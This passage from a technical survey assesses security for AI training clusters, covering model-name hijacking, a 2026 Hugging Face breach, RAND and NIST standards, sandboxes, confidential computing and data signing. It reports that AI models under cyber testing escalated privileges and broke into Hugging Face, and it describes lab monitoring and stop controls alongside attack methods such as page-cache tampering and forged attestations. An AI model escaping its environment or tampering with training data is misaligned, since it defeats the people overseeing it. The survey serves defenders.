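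Unit 42 found that two commercial platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, offered models whose author accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each platform, the team registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to its own servers. When the platforms deployed the models, the team gained access to the environments running them. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited rights. On Azure, the team got the permissions of the deployed service, which it describes as an initial point of access to a customer's cloud environment. It later removed the harmful code.

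These were demonstrations, and Unit 42 does not report that criminals had used the method. It found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to names open for registration. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an author. The scans protect users of Vertex AI but not people whose own programs download models directly.

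File permissions don't prevent this, because the program is allowed to download and load models. Unit 42 advises developers to request an exact version. Hugging Face identifies each version by a hash that depends on its contents, so a newcomer who reused the model's name could not give different files the old version's hash. The download would fail instead of letting a stranger's program run.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

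In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July. The dataset ran code on a worker, one of the machines that process uploaded data. The intruder then gained control of the whole node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend.

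The dataset could run code in two ways, through a loader that accepted code from outside and through a flaw in how the service handled a dataset's configuration file. Hugging Face had removed loading scripts from its public Datasets library in 2025, so its own processing service evidently still had a feature that the company had decided was too risky for users. File permissions could not have prevented this first step, because the worker's job was to process datasets that strangers had uploaded, and the code ran with the worker's rights.

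It is unclear from the notice how the intruder then gained control of the node, which a container or an ordinary account should have prevented. The intruder may have exploited a kernel flaw, in which case correctly working access controls would have stopped the attack at the worker. The container may instead have had too many rights, so that the kernel allowed the attack because its configuration permitted it.

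The intruder could then use the credentials to access the other clusters without exploiting another flaw in Linux, because a cluster treats anyone with a valid credential as the service to which that credential belongs. File permissions on the worker couldn't have limited the damage, because root can read every file on the node.

The intruder was an AI agent system that carried out many thousands of actions. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability, were responsible and had also escalated their privileges in OpenAI's research environment.

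Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It wrote that it had "found no evidence" of tampering with the public models and datasets, and that it had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. The finding about its own software is stronger, because a company can rebuild its packages from source and compare the results, but it usually has no independent copy of every model its users have uploaded.

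The early findings also changed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face was still assessing the effects on customers when it published its first notice. Hugging Face added a detailed timeline and findings about customer content on 27 July, and later corrected the reported length of the campaign and its description of the datasets. Such changes are normal in an investigation, but they are a reason to treat any first notice as provisional, including the one about Lengau.

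Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

### How attacks come to light

Many of these attackers revealed themselves by disrupting something. Goku's engineers started investigating because their runs kept failing. Lengau's users complained that the machine was slow. A developer discovered the LiteLLM attack when an error in the malicious code used up a computer's memory. The Hugging Face intruder left more than 17,000 recorded events, and automated monitoring connected enough of them to raise an alarm.

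A careful attacker could avoid most of this. Someone who used a stolen account to copy one checkpoint at night would not slow anything down. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments did not change the models' ordinary behaviour, and an altered page in the page cache disappears when the node restarts. None of the incidents described here involved an altered cache, perhaps because nobody has used the method on a training cluster or because nobody who did has been caught.

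Victims also decide what to publish. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but made no public statement until the story leaked through WeChat messages two months later. Outsiders might otherwise never have heard of the case. Hugging Face published its notice within days, but it has many public users and had to warn them to replace their access tokens. A company that trains models for its own use has less reason to disclose an incident.

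The reports also understate how often file permissions work. When permissions block an intruder, he gets an error message and perhaps gives up, and no one publishes a news story or a disclosure about it. A collection of successful attacks therefore can't show what share of attempts permissions stopped. On a cluster with hundreds of users, permissions may stop most attempts, especially casual ones, such as a researcher trying to open a colleague's unpublished results out of curiosity.

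## Written standards compared with general systems security

Many of the attackers in these incidents used access they had been given. Organisations use written rules to decide who should have access, who has to approve a change and how soon an administrator installs a patch, because Linux doesn't determine these things. The published rules for AI training focus on theft and cover tampering much less.

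### Five levels of protection for model weights

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including escalating privileges and exploiting unpatched software, incorrect settings, forgotten copies with weaker protection, and flaws in machine-learning software. Only eight of these were probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of state hackers.

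RAND then defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | access controls, access logs, no more rights than necessary |
| 2 | professionals making a moderate effort | weights only on servers, a record of every copy |
| 3 | criminal groups and insiders | central storage, access through restricted software, approval by more than one person |
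| 4 | most operations by leading state hackers | isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| 5 | the top-priority operations of the most capable states | storage on a completely separate network |

RAND's security levels do not cover an employee who misuses an ordinary account until level 3. A company could therefore fully meet level 2 and still have no particular defence against somebody like the ByteDance intern. RAND acknowledges that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2.

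The levels summarise expert opinion, and RAND offers them as a rough guide, not a certificate. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the rest. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought restricting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged on the list than about which ones contributed most to security.

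For a training cluster, the main limitation of the levels is that they cover only weight theft. RAND left out data poisoning because it seldom helps anyone steal weights. Some of the measures would also protect against poisoning. At level 3, for instance, any code with access to the weights should be simple and use as little outside software as possible. This would rule out letting `trainbot` load packages from a directory that 40 researchers can change.

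Limits on outgoing data do little against tampering. They could greatly slow a thief copying a 204-gigabyte model like Lablup's, but someone who wants to edit seven neurons, as Zeng and colleagues did, has to send only a few hundred kilobytes into the cluster.

Restricted software is also harder to use during training. RAND points out that most uses of a finished model don't require free access to all its weights, so a company can put a narrow interface in front of them. But a training job has to read and rewrite every weight, so the account that runs it needs broad access rights.

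RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same scheme to the techniques behind a model, listing 44 ways to steal them and defining another five security levels. RAND believes most leading developers may already follow many of the lower-level measures. Like the earlier report, this one deals with disclosure, so there is still no equivalent set of levels for protecting a training run from tampering.

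### NIST's guidance for supercomputers

Guo and colleagues write in their 2024 guide for NIST that file permissions and the operating system's other checks are often the only boundary between users, and that root access on one compute node may give root access to every machine in the system, depending on its configuration. Most supercomputer file systems leave access checks to the nodes that use them. A rogue machine that connects to such a file system can control all the data on it, so Guo and colleagues advise administrators not to make the file system available outside the cluster unless the storage protocol properly authenticates users.

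NIST followed this guide with more detailed rules in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The rules start from NIST's standard list of security measures for systems of moderate importance and adapt 60 of them to supercomputers. The public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), contains 288 measures in all.

Under the draft, only administrators may log in to the storage servers. Researchers reach their files through the file system on the compute nodes, and may use only the nodes the scheduler has assigned them. Rights in one part of the system don't automatically apply in another. Even with these rules, an intruder with root on a compute node could pose as `trainbot` over basic NFS.

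The draft's rule on integrity leaves a larger gap. It says administrators should check system software for unauthorised changes, but it excludes software that users install and data they manage. On the example cluster, that leaves out the shared Python environment and probably the checkpoints too. Guo and colleagues also consider regular checks of an entire large file system infeasible. When a centre can't log everything, they recommend giving the lowest priority to the storage and compute nodes, where someone would alter a checkpoint or a cached page.

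Guo and colleagues set no deadline for patches. They note that jobs may run for longer than an organisation's normal patching period and say that this needs "special handling". Some general standards are stricter: Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme gives organisations 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws, and the payment-card industry's standard gives them a month. Even a cluster that met the 14-day limit would have been exposed to a publicly known way of gaining root access for about four weeks in spring 2026.

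Guo and colleagues recommend restarting each node after a job as one way to keep a user's leftover data from reaching the next user. A restart would also remove any changes that a previous user had made to the page cache, but it can't protect a job from someone who is using the same node at the same time.

The NIST documents fit a university supercomputer better than a rented cluster. Guo and colleagues say that a system with several tenants may need its own set of rules.

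### Software that trusts the network

The processes in a training job exchange messages across many machines. According to PyTorch's security policy, the parts of the library that handle these messages are meant only for internal networks. For speed, they don't check who is connecting or encrypt the messages. The policy warns that anyone who can reach them over the network can run code with the rights of the account that started the job.

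Ray, an open-source system for running Python programs across many machines, depends on similar assumptions. Its documentation tells operators to run it on a controlled network with trusted code, and to set up separate clusters for groups that need to be isolated from each other. When researchers reported in 2023 that Ray's job interface accepted work without a login, Anyscale, which develops Ray, replied that this was by design. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had for months been exploiting Ray servers left open to the internet. Later versions of Ray include an optional check for a secret token.

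File permissions don't help here, because they don't control who can connect to a network port. Guo and colleagues warn that other users of a login node may be able to use a port that one user has opened.

The earlier definition of indirect write access therefore needs another term. Let N(j) be the accounts that can connect to job j, if the job runs what it receives without checking the sender:

```
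I(f) = D(f), plus N(j), plus I(g) for every file g in R(j),
       for every job j that runs under an account in D(f)
```

Suppose the example cluster's administrators have made root the owner of the shared Python environment. By the original definition, only `trainbot` then has indirect write access to the final weights. But if researchers' jobs can connect to `trainbot`'s job over the cluster network, N(j) contains all 40 researchers, and they again count as having indirect write access. Keeping them out requires network rules that separate their jobs from `trainbot`'s, as well as correct ownership of every file.

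Other server software has moved away from this kind of trust. Since 2016, the database Redis in its default configuration has refused connections from other machines until the operator sets a password. Many companies also follow a principle called zero trust, which means not trusting a machine just because it is on the internal network. RAND includes an advanced form of zero trust in level 3, so a laboratory that uses PyTorch at that level has to add the missing checks around it.

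### What AI laboratories say about their own systems

AI companies have published some of their security measures, but these are their own statements, and outsiders can verify very little of them.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters that run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Staff need approval from more than one person to access storage containing model weights, and the permission expires after a set time. Programs can connect only to approved internet addresses. Changes to the infrastructure's configuration code also need approval from several people. For some riskier tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, which handles most of a container's requests itself so that fewer of them reach the host's kernel. OpenAI also allowed exceptions to its rules when research required them.

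At about the same time, OpenAI proposed six further measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, they included trusted computing for AI chips and better isolation of networks and tenants.

The 2024 measures did not prevent OpenAI's models from escalating their privileges in its research environment and breaking into Hugging Face two years later. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, reports that OpenAI had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent privileges. Both steps imply that researchers or their programs had more access than they needed. OpenAI also began to require stronger isolation for every job that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model.

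This statement is more convincing than the 2024 one because it also describes the drawbacks of the changes. OpenAI reports long delays to its research and says a significant number of jobs are still paused. Monitoring the models' behaviour added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work.

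OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research jobs, a central order can halt the model's output within 35 seconds. That is fast enough to interrupt a long intrusion, but a program could alter a cached file or a checkpoint much sooner. The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or program has noticed the problem and given the order.

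Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security measures in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said they consisted of more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a list of programs allowed to run on employees' computers, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The standard is meant to stop groups such as criminal hackers. It does not cover protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request more access. Many of the people who train models presumably fall into that group, so the published standard leaves unclear whether one of them could misuse an account.

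Google DeepMind ties its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's levels. The February 2025 version recommended level 2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations don't show which level Google's own clusters have reached.

None of the three companies discloses in these documents how quickly it patches its training nodes, how many people have root access, or whether its storage servers verify individual users. These details would be a better guide to the danger from an ordinary account than the number of controls. The law may create some outside pressure for disclosure, since OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices meet new requirements in California and the EU.

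### What a second person's approval adds

Requiring a second person's approval is the modern form of Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a sensitive action should need two keys. Unlike file permissions, it can protect against a dishonest researcher or an intruder with a researcher's password.

A simple calculation shows how much it could help. Suppose n people can change a file, and each has an independent probability p of being dishonest or having a stolen account. If one person can act alone, the chance that at least one of them is a threat is:

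```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If every change needs two people, an attacker needs at least two compromised accounts, and the chance of that is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n − n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1)
```

The table uses an invented risk of 1% per person.

| People with access | Chance that one compromised account exists | Chance that two exist |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

In this example, requiring a second person reduces the risk more than cutting the group from 40 people to 10, and doing both reduces it much further. This may partly resolve the disagreement among RAND's experts, because a company that can't limit access to a few dozen people can still stop staff from acting alone.

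Real accounts aren't independent, however, because one malicious package could compromise half a team in a day. The calculation also holds only if the second person would spot the problem. A colleague who approves every request within seconds adds little protection, and even a careful reviewer might accept a fixed random seed, as the commenter on Gelman's blog imagined.

The approval must also cover every program and package that `trainbot` runs. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe approval for access to weights, but a researcher on the example cluster who edits `loader.py` never asks for that access, because `trainbot` already has it. OpenAI's rule for infrastructure code comes closer to covering these files, though the company doesn't say whether the rule also covers the training code that researchers write.

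Ordinary software companies often do better on this point. Many require a second engineer to review code before it runs on their main servers. Google has described a system, Binary Authorization for Borg, that enforces such a rule automatically by letting a program with access to users' data start only if it came from reviewed code. A training team could use the same method for its main run. The approval has to apply to the exact contents of each file, or someone could swap a package between the review and the start of the job.

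NIST's full catalogue of security measures includes options for requiring two people to approve an action, but none of these is among the 288 measures in its draft for supercomputers. The draft does include rules for separating duties and reviewing configuration changes.

### Four kinds of shared computer

The table compares common arrangements. Individual clusters can be much better or worse, and the last column relies on what companies have chosen to publish.

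| | Public cloud | University supercomputer | Rented GPU cluster | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What separates users | usually virtual machines | file permissions and the kernel | separate machines, virtual machines or containers | containers and access policies, with stronger isolation for untrusted code at OpenAI |
| Who has root | the customer in a virtual machine, the provider underneath | the centre's staff | often the customer | not published |
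| How fast patches arrive | the provider patches the hosts, the customer patches its own systems | hours to weeks for the serious flaws of 2026 | monthly or less often at most tested providers | not published |
| How storage identifies users | signed requests for object storage; file systems vary | often by a number that the node sends | often by the same number, plus network and volume rules | by a cloud login for weights at OpenAI |
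| Whether changes need a second person | if the customer chooses | rarely for researchers' files | if the customer chooses | for access to weights at OpenAI and Anthropic |

University supercomputers depend most on the kernel to separate users. Public cloud tenants can usually get root access without an exploit, so providers put a hypervisor between tenants.

The difference in storage is just as important. In a large public cloud, a program normally signs each request to object storage with a secret key, and the storage service checks the signature. As with Kerberos tickets, an intruder with root on one machine can use only the keys found there. OpenAI's arrangement for weights runs on a public cloud and, as expected, seems closer to this design.

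On a rented cluster, customers often have root, and the storage may accept the user IDs their machines send without checking them. The cluster's security can then depend on network and volume rules, which failed at some of the providers SemiAnalysis tested.

### Whether the usual reasons justify weaker controls

People who run training clusters most often cite speed as their reason for departing from ordinary security practice. Guo and colleagues write that supercomputer users may value security only as long as it doesn't noticeably slow their work.

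The argument holds for traffic between GPUs. A fast network port can carry 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. If one processor core can encrypt about one gigabyte a second, a rough figure for current chips, encrypting the traffic from a single port would take about 50 cores. Guo and colleagues accept that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet and suggest private networks instead.

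The performance argument against encryption is much weaker for storage. Each checkpoint in the Lablup study was about 1,295 gigabytes, split across 60 nodes, so each node would have had to encrypt about 22 gigabytes every 2.2 hours. At 1 gigabyte per second, that would take one core about 22 seconds. Encryption might also slow training somewhat, since Schuppli and colleagues found that even writing checkpoints in the background caused brief drops in training speed on Alps. Still, the overhead would be tiny compared with that of encrypting the GPU traffic.

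PyTorch's policy gives performance as the reason for omitting both encryption and identity checks, but this is an even weaker reason for omitting identity checks than for omitting encryption. Encryption has to process every byte, while a program can prove its identity once, when it opens a connection that a training job may keep for days. Making root the owner of a shared Python environment doesn't slow the GPUs either.

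Training programs also need direct access to hardware. One machine's network card can read or write another machine's memory without involving the kernel, and Guo and colleagues warn that the kernel's protections are then lost. This differs from most office systems, but it mainly affects machines working on the same job, and a provider can still use the network to isolate those machines from all others. Public clouds rent out virtual machines with direct access to GPUs, so needing direct access doesn't by itself force customers to share a kernel.

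Researchers need to run their own code, and Guo and colleagues consider it impractical to keep a list of approved programs on a machine where people write new ones every day. Public clouds also run whatever their customers bring, but they isolate it. That argument against a list doesn't apply to `trainbot`, because its main job may run nearly the same program for three months, and a team that trains one large model can review that program before it starts.

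A finished training set can practically be checked despite its size because it should never change, whereas nobody can regularly check petabytes of files that hundreds of people keep changing. At one gigabyte a second per core, computing checksums for all 63 terabytes of the Apertus dataset would take about 17.5 core-hours, a trivial amount next to the training run. The storage system would have to deliver all the data for the check, but the training job reads it anyway and could check each part as it arrives.

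A shortage of staff is a better explanation for universities than for companies. Schuppli and colleagues note that public centres have tighter limits on money and staff than leading commercial ones. On Alps, they rely heavily on monitoring outgoing traffic and on teaching users about risky software, partly through a Slack channel and weekly drop-in sessions. This teaching can prevent careless mistakes but won't stop a dishonest user.

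Yet the table shows universities patching faster than most of the tested rental companies. The comparison isn't quite fair, since one entry concerns emergencies and the other routine work, but it does suggest that priorities matter as well as budgets. Universities also had more reason to patch quickly, because their users share a kernel.

### Where ordinary practice falls short

Training clusters have caught up with ordinary security practice in controlling who gets in. NIST's draft requires a second login factor, and OpenAI describes keeping passwords and keys in a dedicated store, granting access that expires, and regular testing by outside specialists. Clusters lag behind in controlling what users and programs can do once inside. Their storage servers and training software often accept what another machine sends without verifying it, whereas a bank would have trouble passing an audit if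 any program on its network could act as any customer.

But copying a bank's controls would not be enough, because a bank can check its records against receipts and statements held by others, while nobody has an independent record of what a model's weights ought to be. If an attacker poisons a run in its second week, every later backup contains the damage, and restoring the newest one brings it back. Guo and colleagues suggest that supercomputer centres should plan to reload users' data from outside sources instead of backing up everything, because they say intermediate results have little value of their own. In a long training run, the intermediate results are the checkpoints, and replacing them could mean repeating months of work.

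General security standards also assume that the people and programs using a system are separate from the data it stores. But a model in training may write code and run it on the same cluster that holds its weights, so the file an administrator is trying to protect can, once loaded, become an attacker with user-level access to that cluster. OpenAI now requires isolation even for ordinary software that could be compromised while processing a model's output.

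## Tests of defences that do not rely on file permissions

The isolation that OpenAI now requires for untrusted code should hold even if that code gains root access inside it. Other defences check whether the data, code or weights have changed, in case an intruder gets through anyway. Researchers have measured the overhead of several of these defences, though mostly on one machine at a time.

### Separate servers and virtual machines

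A provider can give each tenant whole servers, so that a user who becomes root controls only a server their own tenant rents. This doesn't slow training, but GPUs sit idle when a tenant has too little work for them. Virtual machines are more flexible because the provider can create and move them within minutes. The hypervisor usually gives a virtual machine whole GPUs, so GPU computation runs at nearly full speed. Most of the slowdown comes from the CPU, main memory and network.

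Gershon, Seelam and colleagues (2024) compared virtual machines with bare-metal servers that had eight A100 GPUs each in *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*. The virtual machines performed poorly with default settings. After engineers adjusted the firmware, network cards, hypervisor and guest system, network performance rose two- to tenfold, and the test jobs ran at most about 5% slower than on a bare-metal server.

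Other tests measured virtual machines without such tuning. On mdx II, a Japanese research cloud, a virtual machine that filled a whole server kept its computing speed but lost 22% of its memory throughput. *Performance analysis of mdx II* (2025) attributes this partly to virtual processors not being tied to particular physical ones. *MaLV-OS* (Bitchebe and Balmau, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 13% on older V100 GPUs, but 37% for a model trained on medical scans with eight GPUs. The CPU has to prepare those scans during training. A language model that reads ready-made tokens needs little such preparation, so IBM's figure is probably a better guide for it, provided the virtual machine is tuned.

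On the example cluster, administrators could run the researchers' jobs and `trainbot`'s main job in separate virtual machines. A researcher who became root would have no access to the page cache from which `trainbot` reads. But with basic NFS, they could still send `trainbot`'s user number to the storage server and overwrite a checkpoint. To prevent this, the storage server must also restrict each virtual machine to its own users, as Lustre can. These measures do not protect against the provider, which controls the hypervisor.

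### Sandboxes with a second kernel

gVisor, the sandbox that OpenAI has used for some risky tasks, serves as a second kernel between a container and the host, which gives a user-level attacker fewer ways to reach a flaw in the host's own. According to *Caging the Agents* (2026), it makes sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower. That matters little while a language model trains on text, but more to a job that has to load a large checkpoint.

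The sandbox should slow GPU work less. According to the gVisor project (2023), programs exchange most data with the GPU through shared memory, where the sandbox adds no delay. The project calls the overhead negligible, but its explanation is not an independent measurement.

gVisor's protection is also weaker around the GPU. *GPU Support*, in gVisor's documentation, states that the sandbox forwards a program's GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host. The original design document, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), rules out adding isolation between GPU jobs beyond what the driver and hardware provide. An attacker might therefore still be able to reach a flaw in the driver like the one that GPUBreach used.

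Im lists gVisor among the measures that stop Copy Fail, reasoning that it doesn't share the host's page cache. But according to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of files that come from the host. It may still stop an attacker inside the sandbox, who can't call the faulty part of the host's kernel directly. However, a training job inside the sandbox might read a cached file that an attacker outside had altered. Administrators therefore need to sandbox the programs they distrust, and sandboxing only the job they want to protect may not help.

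Some developers prefer to run containers in small virtual machines, each with its own Linux kernel. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a service that runs disposable environments for training and testing a model. The service's developers began with gVisor alone. They later moved some environments to Kata Containers, which starts a small virtual machine for each group of containers, because it behaved more like ordinary Linux.

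Sandbox engines have had far fewer published flaws than the Linux kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) counts about 3,500 in Linux, roughly 300 times as many as in the five engines it studied. The engines are much smaller, but fewer people have probably searched them for flaws. Cloud Hypervisor, which the Beam developers use, had no published flaw that could let a program escape to the host until 2026.

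### Encrypted memory and attestation

Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data even from the provider. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. Before sending any data, the customer can request an attestation, a report signed by the hardware that contains hashes of the software started in the virtual machine. The customer compares these hashes with the expected values and sends nothing if they differ.

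Early confidential-computing hardware protected only the processor. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 140 works, many of which had to split their data into small pieces to fit into the protected memory. NVIDIA's recent server GPUs extend the protection to the GPU and its connections, and produce their own attestation.

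In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same training jobs on one machine with and without confidential computing. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops attestation software, but they report the unfavourable results too.

| Training job on eight B200 GPUs | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Slowdown |
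|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, mainly 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| about 43 billion parameters, only some active at a time | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The arithmetic itself runs as fast as before. The time goes into encrypting the results that the GPUs exchange.

A large run also has to exchange results between machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure this. Normally a network card reads GPU memory directly, but the protected mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processor's memory on both sides. Each GPU's encrypted path to the processor carries about 10 gigabytes a second. IBM's unencrypted tests give a rough idea of how much this detour slows transfers. With 1,024 GPUs, large messages travelled at 20 to 30 gigabytes a second when network cards had direct access, and at about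 6 through the processor. The slowdown for a run like that of Apertus could therefore be far above 13%. Asad and Grunseid expect a new hardware standard to restore direct access, but their test system doesn't support it yet.

The protected mode also turns off detailed profiling of GPU programs, because the timings could reveal secrets. A team that already struggles to tell a faulty chip from sabotage would have less evidence to work with.

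The encryption does not protect against a user-level attacker inside the same virtual machine. If a researcher used Copy Fail there, the machine's own kernel would make the write, and the processor would treat it as legitimate. Standard attestation wouldn't reveal the change either, because it covers the software at start-up. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) includes the virtual machine in what a customer of NVIDIA's system has to trust.

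The protection is strongest against a provider's administrator who works remotely, and weaker against someone in the data centre. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server and its memory. They used the encrypted traffic it recorded to recover the key that an Intel server uses to sign its attestations, and could then forge an attestation for any machine. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, so the customer's check succeeded while GPU jobs ran without protection.

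Such an attacker needs time alone with the server and control of its operating system. Customers can't expect a quick fix because Intel (2025) and AMD, whose chips have a similar weakness, both consider physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) contains no plans for a fix. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from processors in known, guarded buildings, which again requires trusting the building's operator.

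Some attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites WeSee, which used malicious interrupts that a hypervisor can send.

The papers also disagree about tampering. Asad and Grunseid write that the hardware detects changes to protected memory, and their tests assume this. Chuang and colleagues write that server processors lack the integrity and replay protection of earlier PC chips, a trade-off that lets them encrypt much more memory. For a customer who fears sabotage more than theft, detecting changes matters more than keeping the data secret, and the performance tests can't show whether the hardware does so.

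### Signatures and write-once storage

A cryptographic hash reduces a file of any size to a short number that no other file can practically be made to match. A developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models this way in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's directory and signs the list of hashes. It can use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to a person's login and records it in a public log.

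In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on a CPU. They report that hashing on the GPU was up to 269 times faster, but that figure is for a hash function that CPUs handle slowly. Most of the gains were far smaller for SHA-256, which CPUs have special instructions for. For a text dataset in small batches, checking on the GPU took 5% of the time spent loading and preparing the data, compared with 76% on the CPU.

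A signature exposes changes by anyone who lacks the private key, including the provider and root on the storage server. But if `trainbot` signs its own checkpoints, an intruder with root on its node can have an altered checkpoint signed too. Gan and Ghodsi avoid this problem by assuming that the machines that sign and verify are secure. A separate signing device would keep the intruder from copying the key, but it would still sign whatever the job sent.

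Write-once storage prevents changes instead of detecting them. The storage service won't let anyone, including the file's owner, alter or delete a file until a set date. This stops both an attacker with user-level access and an intruder with root on a compute node, whichever user ID they send. The provider's staff could still destroy the disks, and perhaps bypass the lock.

The main drawback of locking checkpoints is the storage they take up. The Lablup cluster produced about 14 terabytes of checkpoints a day, so keeping two weeks of them would take nearly 200 terabytes. A team could instead lock only one checkpoint a day, which would take about 18 terabytes.

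Write-once storage often works by keeping versions. Someone with write permission can't change the locked version but can upload a new one under the same name, and a job that requests the latest version will get the new one. To prevent this, the job has to request an exact version or check a hash. A lock also doesn't help if the checkpoint was already poisoned when the job saved it.

### A file that changes after the check

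In this example, a developer has split a dataset into shards and signed each one. One shard contains four tokens. A real signature would use a hash such as SHA-256, but for simplicity the developer here multiplies each token by its position and adds the results.

```
signed shard:   17   4  92   8     1·17 + 2·4 + 3·92 + 4·8 = 333
altered copy:   17   4  61   8     1·17 + 2·4 + 3·61 + 4·8 = 240
```

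An attacker with an ordinary account on the compute node then alters the cached copy, for example through Copy Fail.

| Time | Event | Hash of the stored file | Hash of the node's cached copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | the storage server checks the signature | 333 | no copy yet |
| 09:05 | the training job opens the shard | 333 | 333 |
| 09:20 | the attacker changes the third token in memory | 333 | 240 |
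| 09:30 | the model trains on the shard | 333 | 240 |
| 11:00 | the kernel discards the cached copy | 333 | no copy |
| 12:00 | an auditor checks the signature again | 333 | no copy |

Both checks succeed even though the model trained on a token that the developer never signed, because the signature covers the file in storage and the job used different bytes. Security researchers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

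If the check runs on the compute node, the data can still change between the check and training. Many programs use memory mapping, which lets them work on the kernel's cached pages without copying them. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) note in *PAL*M* that Hugging Face's library uses memory mapping by default. A job that hashed the mapped shard at 09:10 would detect no change and still train on the altered token at 09:30.

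A safer program copies each record into its own memory, hashes that copy and trains on it. Copy Fail can't change the copy, but an attacker who has become root can still alter it or switch off the hash check.

Gan and Ghodsi hash the data later, once it reaches the GPU, but their program compares the result with the signature only after processing the whole dataset. That may be acceptable for an image classifier that goes through its data many times. A language model usually reads each text once, so a mismatch would be detected only after training ended. Signing each file of the Apertus dataset separately would allow earlier detection, but only if the job finished one file before mixing in records from the next.

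Chantasantitam and colleagues combine such hashing with confidential computing. Their program hashes each record together with its position number as the job samples it, then multiplies the hashes and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. Here is the same calculation with small invented hashes and the prime 11:

```
records 1, 2, 3 in order:                    3 · 5 · 7 = 105, remainder 6
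the same requests in another order:          7 · 3 · 5 = 105, remainder 6
storage returns record 3 for 2, and 2 for 3: 3 · 4 · 9 = 108, remainder 9
```

Random sampling doesn't change the result, but storage that returns the wrong record does. The job can include the final value in its attestation, along with hashes of the settings and the finished model.

Hashing each record added 5.6% to the time needed to train a small version of GPT-2. Each hash took about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of the model, so the relative overhead is smaller for larger models. It was 1.4% when the team fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters. When the whole dataset fitted into protected memory, a single hash at the start was enough and added 0.014%. These figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself, and the team leaves training across several machines to future work.

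The design stops a provider or an intruder on the host from altering the data unnoticed. It assumes the virtual machine's own kernel is sound, so an attacker inside the virtual machine who could alter cached pages might still change a mapped record after it is hashed and before it is used.

### Recording the order and repeating part of the run

As the second line of that calculation shows, such a hash cannot detect a sampling program that requests genuine records in a harmful order, because the order does not change the result. Gan and Ghodsi's method adds hashes instead of multiplying them, and seems to have the same limitation.

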